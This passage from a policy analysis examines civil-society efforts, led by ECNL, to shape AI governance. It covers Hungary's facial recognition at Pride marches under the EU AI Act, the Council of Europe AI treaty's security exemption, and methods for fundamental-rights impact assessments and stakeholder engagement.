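One question is whether the identification happens in real time. The Act's definition includes short delays, and the Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place. A march can last for hours, so police with a direct connection could identify people who are still there. But the groups were inferring from the legislation that police could connect during a demonstration, and they had filed a freedom of information request to check. Article 5 bans the use of such systems, so a law that permits real-time identification does not prove that police have carried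 it out. A Commission spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether the use was real-time or retrospective, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

The other question is whether fining marchers counts as law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences. The groups have a stronger case on this point. Hungarian law treats data processing in infraction cases as law enforcement, EU courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label, and organising a banned assembly is a crime. The groups also point out that if fining marchers did not count, people suspected of minor offences would have less protection than those suspected of crimes.

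If the use is real-time, it is illegal, and an impact assessment cannot make it legal. If it is retrospective, it is high-risk, but after the postponement in the Digital Omnibus, a police system already in use might not need an assessment until August 2030, and the public would not see the assessment even then.

The government could also have claimed the national security exemption, which would have removed the need for any assessment. It had not done so when Tech Policy Press published ECNL's research in *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* in 2025, though ECNL thought the claim would be easy to make. It would have been hard to defend, because the government had justified the ban as child protection and a Pride march does not threaten the structures of the state.

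ECNL coordinated an open letter from more than 40 organisations urging the Commission to investigate. In September 2025, before the Pécs march, ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union called for infringement proceedings. According to ECNL, Hungary's use of face recognition was still unchallenged a year after the law passed.

Politics has changed more than the courts have. Viktor Orbán's party lost the April 2026 election, and by June prosecutors had dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor and the organiser of Pécs Pride. Amnesty International (2026) warned that the assembly law still needed amending. Robson (2026) reports in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* that the 2026 Budapest march took place without restrictions.

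On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the ban on showing or promoting homosexuality to children from the child protection law (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, 2026). The assembly ban refers to that law, so it has probably lost most of its effect. But neither Robson nor Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions a repeal of the face recognition rule, which applies to every infraction, including jaywalking. In June, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee had proposed returning face recognition to its earlier scope while the government consulted the public on which uses are necessary and proportionate.

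### Who can complain for a protester

ECNL and its partners said that organisations can represent people under the Act only when consumer rights are involved. An organisation could complain on behalf of people harmed by credit scoring, but not protesters whom police had scanned.

This is correct for collective court actions, because an EU directive lets approved organisations enforce the Act for consumers, while protesters have no equivalent. But Article 85 lets any "natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. A registered association is a legal person, so the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union could complain in its own name about the vans at Pride. Under the EU's separate directive on police data, a protester can also authorise a non-profit to complain to the data protection authority.

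The weakness of the Act's complaint process is that, as ECNL and its partners noted, the authority does not have to respond to a complaint, though it must take it into account when it conducts investigations.

### The Council of Europe treaty

ECNL fought a similar exemption in the Framework Convention. According to the Council of Europe, its 46 member states negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. ECNL was among the 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry who also took part.

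Civil society groups took part in the process but were not present for the negotiations. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, describes confidential drafting sessions and cites reports that the United States secured the exclusion of civil society from them. Stoyanova also notes that confidentiality is normal for Council of Europe treaties. The committee's chair defended it by arguing that delegates need to be able to speak without being quoted in public.

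The observers asked for a broad definition of AI, no exceptions for defence or national security, and participation by marginalised groups. Müller reported in *Battle in Strasbourg* that in mid-2023 eleven organisations, including the conference of non-governmental organisations that ECNL represented, issued a statement urging governments to put people before commercial interests and add effective safeguards. ECNL collected further signatures for the statement.

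They lost on security. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty. It also does not require states to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. This is slightly better than the AI Act's exemption because it restates the obligations that remain. But those obligations already existed, and a state that uses the clause does not have to assess its security systems under the treaty.

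The treaty also covers companies less fully than the observers wanted. Early drafts applied directly to private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision, but negotiators had removed both provisions by July 2023. The final treaty covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. Norway chose to apply the obligations.

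In April 2024 ECNL and its partners claimed that the AI Act had "tipped the scales" towards a broad security exemption in the treaty. The timing fits, since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 and the treaty committee finished its draft in March 2024. But negotiators on both texts were already considering the exemption in August 2023, as ECNL and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023). EU countries also make up more than half of the Council of Europe's members, and their governments had been discussing such an exemption for the Act since 2021. It is at least as likely that these governments wanted the exemption in both texts. The Act may have made them less willing to accept a stricter treaty, but the negotiating positions are secret, so the claim is hard to prove.

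ECNL has since tried to narrow the gap by contributing to a Council of Europe handbook on AI and human rights, which explains how existing human-rights protections apply to AI in national security and policing.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, eleven member states had signed it, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel. None had ratified it, though this may have changed since. Even ratification might do little for a protester in Budapest, because the EU has decided to implement the treaty only through the AI Act and other existing EU law.

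## How assessments should be carried out and who should take part

Article 27 lets a deployer complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment without speaking to anyone the system affects. ECNL's *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect* argues that organisations cannot properly identify a system's effects on human rights without doing so. ECNL has published a framework for involving people in assessments and, with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, a guide to the assessment itself.

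### The Framework for Meaningful Engagement

ECNL and SocietyInside, an organisation that studies trust and governance, wrote ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement* (2023) as part of a Danish foreign ministry initiative on technology and democracy. Work began in 2021, and the first version came out on 8 March 2023. More than 300 people and groups contributed before the revised version, ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), appeared. The revised version's credits list Skoric, Wisniak and Porter for ECNL without specifying their roles. Since Porter revised the text under Wisniak's supervision, Skoric may have contributed mostly to the earlier version.

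The framework is for any organisation that designs products or services using AI. According to ECNL, engagement is meaningful when it has:

- a shared purpose, which goes beyond the organisation's own interests
- a trustworthy process, which is inclusive, open, fair and respectful, and which honest and competent people run
- a visible impact on decisions, on the product or on how the organisation governs it

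ECNL distinguishes engagement from consultation, in which people give input but have no control over the result. In engagement, they share ownership from design to deployment and can refuse or dispute what the organisation proposes. If the city in the earlier example bought its fraud score and then asked claimants' groups for comments, that would be consultation. Engagement would start before the purchase, by asking whether the city needs a score at all.

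The framework's practical steps fall short of this definition. The organisation's staff analyse what participants said, decide which suggestions to accept, and explain why they rejected the others. ECNL cites research showing that people do not expect an organisation to adopt every view but want to know why it rejected theirs. Having to give reasons makes it harder for the organisation to ignore participants, but it does not give them ownership. A claimants' group can object to the city's reasons in a further round of feedback, but the city still makes the decision.

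To choose participants, the organisation starts with the people most affected and works outwards. It places each group on a chart according to how much the system affects them and how much influence they have. ECNL's examples of people with high impact and low influence include Uber drivers and migrants who undergo risk assessments at borders. The chart needs careful use, because people who know little about AI can still be seriously affected by it. ECNL gives such people, including elderly communities, as an example of a group with low impact and low influence, but a pensioner among them can still lose a benefit because of a score.

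### What happened in the two pilots

ECNL tested the framework in 2023 and 2024 with the City of Amsterdam and Discord, an online chat platform. At Discord, ECNL worked with the team that builds machine-learning models to flag harmful content, educate users and moderate abuse, with a focus on teenagers. Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* describes the aim as finding out how AI models could better address bullying and harassment.

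ECNL brought in participants from several regions and backgrounds, and Discord's chief legal officer and senior director of policy supported the work. Because the discussions began before there was a product, participants could say what kinds of tool would help or harm them, but Discord had little concrete to show them. At the end, Discord promised to use the feedback in its products and to report the changes. ECNL does not name any feature that Discord had changed by October 2025, and says that the pilot was never an audit.

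The Amsterdam pilot had a more tangible result. The city was developing "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces. ECNL helped the city plan whom to involve, how, and with what budget. A panel of residents recommended lights and recognisable stickers so people could see which bikes were scanning, and the city added them. Some residents also said WhatsApp and email would suit them better than the city's existing channels.

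In its *Impact Report 2025*, ECNL concludes from the pilots that meaningful engagement is possible in companies and public bodies and can change how they design AI. The Amsterdam markings support this, though only for one visible feature. The Discord pilot shows that a company will take part and make a promise. ECNL helped run both pilots, so it is not a neutral judge of them, and its own checklist recommends independent evaluators.

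The markings also show how engagement can make a contested project look more legitimate. A resident who wants no scanning gets only a label on the scanner. The label helps people notice the camera and object to it, but it does not reduce the scanning. To address this problem, ECNL says organisations should involve people early and tell them in advance what cannot change, so that they can decline to take part. Civil-society groups can use the framework to judge an invitation before accepting it. If they refuse, however, the organisation may go ahead with less critical participants.

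### Time, pay and representation

ECNL lists objections it expects from developers, including that engagement will take twice as long and that participants do not know enough to be useful. Lindsey Andersen of Business for Social Responsibility, which advises companies, suggests in the framework that developers build on their existing user research. This would save time, but many of the people an AI system affects never use it. For example, the fraud score can harm claimants, but only the city's caseworkers use it.

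Early engagement could also save money, since removing misleading data before launch should cost less than reversing hundreds of wrong decisions. But it would do so only if it uncovered a problem the team would otherwise have missed, and the framework gives no costs for either pilot.

A small organisation, such as a migrants' group with two employees, could receive requests from a dozen cities for free advice on long technical documents. ECNL's checklist covers whether the organisation carrying out the assessment pays participants for their time, travel and childcare, and whether it pays civil-society groups as well as individuals, but it sets no rate. Payment may make a group less willing to criticise the city that provides it. ECNL often recommends independent facilitators whom participants trust, and having them handle the payments could reduce this problem.

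Even well-paid participants may not represent the people affected. ECNL prefers first-hand experience but accepts "proxies", such as relatives, researchers and representative organisations. Proxies can speak for people who are afraid to attend, though an advocacy group's staff may have different priorities from its members. Voting on design options does not solve this problem, because influential groups can drown out marginalised ones, as ECNL acknowledges.

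ECNL's checklist suggests generating synthetic data points for underrepresented groups, though it acknowledges that synthetic data has limits. This could make the problem worse. If only three undocumented migrants answer a survey, generating another 30 answers from theirs multiplies their opinions without adding new ones, so it would be more useful to find a fourth person to survey.

There is little evidence on how much engagement improves an assessment compared with careful testing by the organisation's own team. The two pilots cannot show this, because neither compared a team that involved outsiders with one that did not. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews with developers, sellers and users of AI in fields such as asylum, education and employment. FRA called for guidance on fundamental-rights impact assessments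 and for an evidence base.

### The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute

ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, appeared on 12 December 2025. It is mainly for public authorities that deploy high-risk systems. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, and the researcher Michele Loi contributed extensively to its questionnaire. The guide has five phases, which ECNL summarises in an online course, ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*:

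1. Plan the assessment and define the system and its setting.
2. Identify risks to rights, judge their severity and likelihood, and choose measures against them.
3. Decide whether to deploy the system, and publish a summary.
4. Monitor the effects and update the assessment.
5. Consult affected groups, experts and civil society throughout.

In the first phase of assessing its fraud score, the city would decide who carries out the assessment, whom to consult and how to pay for it. In the second, the team would write scenarios of possible harm. Consultation could help here because, according to the course, migrant organisations can point out problems such as language barriers, mismatched documents, informal housing and data that stands in for migrant status. One scenario might be that the score flags a claimant for possible fraud because their name is spelled differently on their residence permit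 and bank account.

In the example, the score wrongly flags 980 of 19,600 honest claimants, or 5 per cent. Suppose 2,000 of the honest claimants are recent migrants, and 400 of these migrants are wrongly flagged. Their risk of being wrongly flagged is 20 per cent, compared with about 3.3 per cent for the other 17,600. A team that looked only at the overall error rate would miss this difference. A statistician could find it without consulting anyone, but would first need a reason to compare the two groups.

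The harm to migrants is therefore quite likely, and severe if the city stops payments immediately, because a family could lose its home before winning an appeal. The city could remove mismatched documents from the score. If that reduced the 400 wrongly flagged migrants to 70, both groups would face roughly the same risk, but the city would still wrongly suspect 650 people. It would also need caseworkers to check each case before stopping a payment. According to ECNL, a strong assessment gives such measures a budget and a person responsible for them, while a weak one relies on general steps such as staff training.

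The guide differs most from Article 27 in its third phase. The city would weigh the remaining risks against the purpose of the score and consider less intrusive options, including not using AI. The course sets no numerical limit, but it says a strong assessment includes the option to delay or abandon the system if the city cannot mitigate the risks. A shortage of caseworkers could be decisive for the city, as under ECNL's 2022 draft. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute adds that the assessment team needs human-rights expertise and a mandate to advise against deployment.

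After launch, the city would monitor whom the score flags and whether the caseworkers' checks catch the errors. A migrants' group could help again, for example by reporting that people had stopped applying for benefits, which the city would not see in its error figures.

Consultation might also identify rights that the city had not considered. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI could affect rights beyond the 23 that the AI Act identifies. But the guide is voluntary, and a city can comply with Article 27 while ignoring the guide's advice on consultation and on when not to deploy.

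### HUDERIA

Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires states to adopt or maintain measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state can choose its own method. The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as one non-binding option.

HUDERIA begins with a context-based risk analysis, which gives a first indication of whether a system could pose significant risks in its planned setting. In an early outline of the method, the Council of Europe proposed rating those risks by their scale, scope and likelihood. A tool that books appointments at the benefits office might need little further work, while the fraud score would need a full assessment.

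The second element is a stakeholder engagement process. The team identifies who could be affected, considers how its own background might limit what it notices, sets goals for the engagement and chooses a method. The team for the fraud score might realise that none of its members has ever claimed benefits, and decide to interview claimants in person instead of sending an online survey. The team then assesses the risks and impacts in detail and plans how to mitigate them. It repeats the work as the system or its setting changes.

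HUDERIA includes several things that Article 27 does not require: engagement with affected people, consideration of harm to democracy and the rule of law, and a plan to prevent or reduce harm as well as a description of safeguards. It also does not depend on a fixed list of high-risk uses. The treaty's language on engagement is more cautious than HUDERIA's, since Article 16 requires states to consider stakeholders' perspectives only "where appropriate".

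ECNL's approach is close to HUDERIA's, and its guide with the Danish Institute also combines engagement, mitigation and repeated review. The main difference is that ECNL has campaigned for a legal duty, while HUDERIA is optional. HUDERIA may have little effect within the EU, which is relying on existing law to implement the treaty. A city could still use HUDERIA to do a better assessment than Article 27 requires.

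### Taking part in writing the rules

Civil-society groups also want a say in the guidelines and standards that put the AI Act into practice. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, August 2024) sets out a plan for this. Its five authors all worked at ECNL. The European AI & Society Fund, which gives grants to civil-society groups, commissioned the report.

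They recommended that civil society and academics develop a model template for the fundamental-rights impact assessment and present it to the AI Office in early 2025. At the time, ECNL was discussing a joint project with Utrecht University. The guide with the Danish Institute, which acknowledges input from two members of Utrecht Data School, seems to be the result. It came out later than planned but 11 months before the AI Office published its own draft.

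Iwańska and colleagues also wanted the national authorities that enforce the Act to tell complainants whether and how they had used their complaints. This would apply ECNL's idea of visible impact to regulators.

#### The Advisory Forum

The Act provides for an Advisory Forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission appoints the Forum's members from industry, start-ups, academia and civil society for two years, which can be extended to four. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat, as do the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies.

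Iwańska and colleagues asked for clear selection criteria, explicit expertise in fundamental rights, and as many seats for civil society as for each of the other groups. ECNL, Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties were already raising this with the Commission. It is unclear whether ECNL later got a seat.

They also wanted to bar organisations funded mainly by technology companies from civil-society seats, along with those that lack a grounding in fundamental rights, such as "longtermist" groups, which focus on humanity's long-term future. The funding rule makes sense because it addresses a conflict of interest. The other restriction is harder to defend. Iwańska and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk distracts policymakers from harms that are already happening, but a group can care about both, and an advisory body benefits from disagreement. Their demand for fundamental-rights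 expertise would protect that perspective without excluding another.

#### Technical standards

Standards matter because a provider that follows an approved one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, and a regulator then has to prove otherwise. Suppose a standard required the supplier of the fraud score to test the score's overall error rate but not its error rate for different groups. The supplier could follow the standard and report a 5 per cent error rate without discovering that the rate for recent migrants was 20 per cent.

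The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. According to Iwańska and colleagues, companies employed most of its experts. Civil society had limited representation through organisations for consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. Other groups lacked the time, money and technical knowledge to take part.

The most practical route they found was a project on fundamental rights within the committee, which the European Trade Union Confederation coordinated. The project was to look for gaps in all the planned standards, and the confederation had offered to pass on comments from outside groups, so a small organisation could contribute without following every working group. ECNL had also set up an informal group with Access Now, Amnesty Tech, the European Disability Forum and others to coordinate their input.

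If the finished standards proved inadequate, civil society could urge the Commission not to approve them, or to write "common specifications" to fill the gaps. This suits human-rights lawyers better than committee work, because they are used to lobbying the Commission. But by then companies may already have built products around the drafts, and governments will want the standards finished.

The plan depends heavily on money. Iwańska and colleagues asked funders to support people who win seats on advisory bodies, pay for coordination and research, and offer emergency grants outside the usual funding rounds. ECNL has an interest in this advice, since it does this kind of work and the same fund paid for its guide with the Danish Institute. But the need is real, because a company can send a salaried engineer to years of standards meetings, while a claimants' group would have to take someone away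 from helping claimants.
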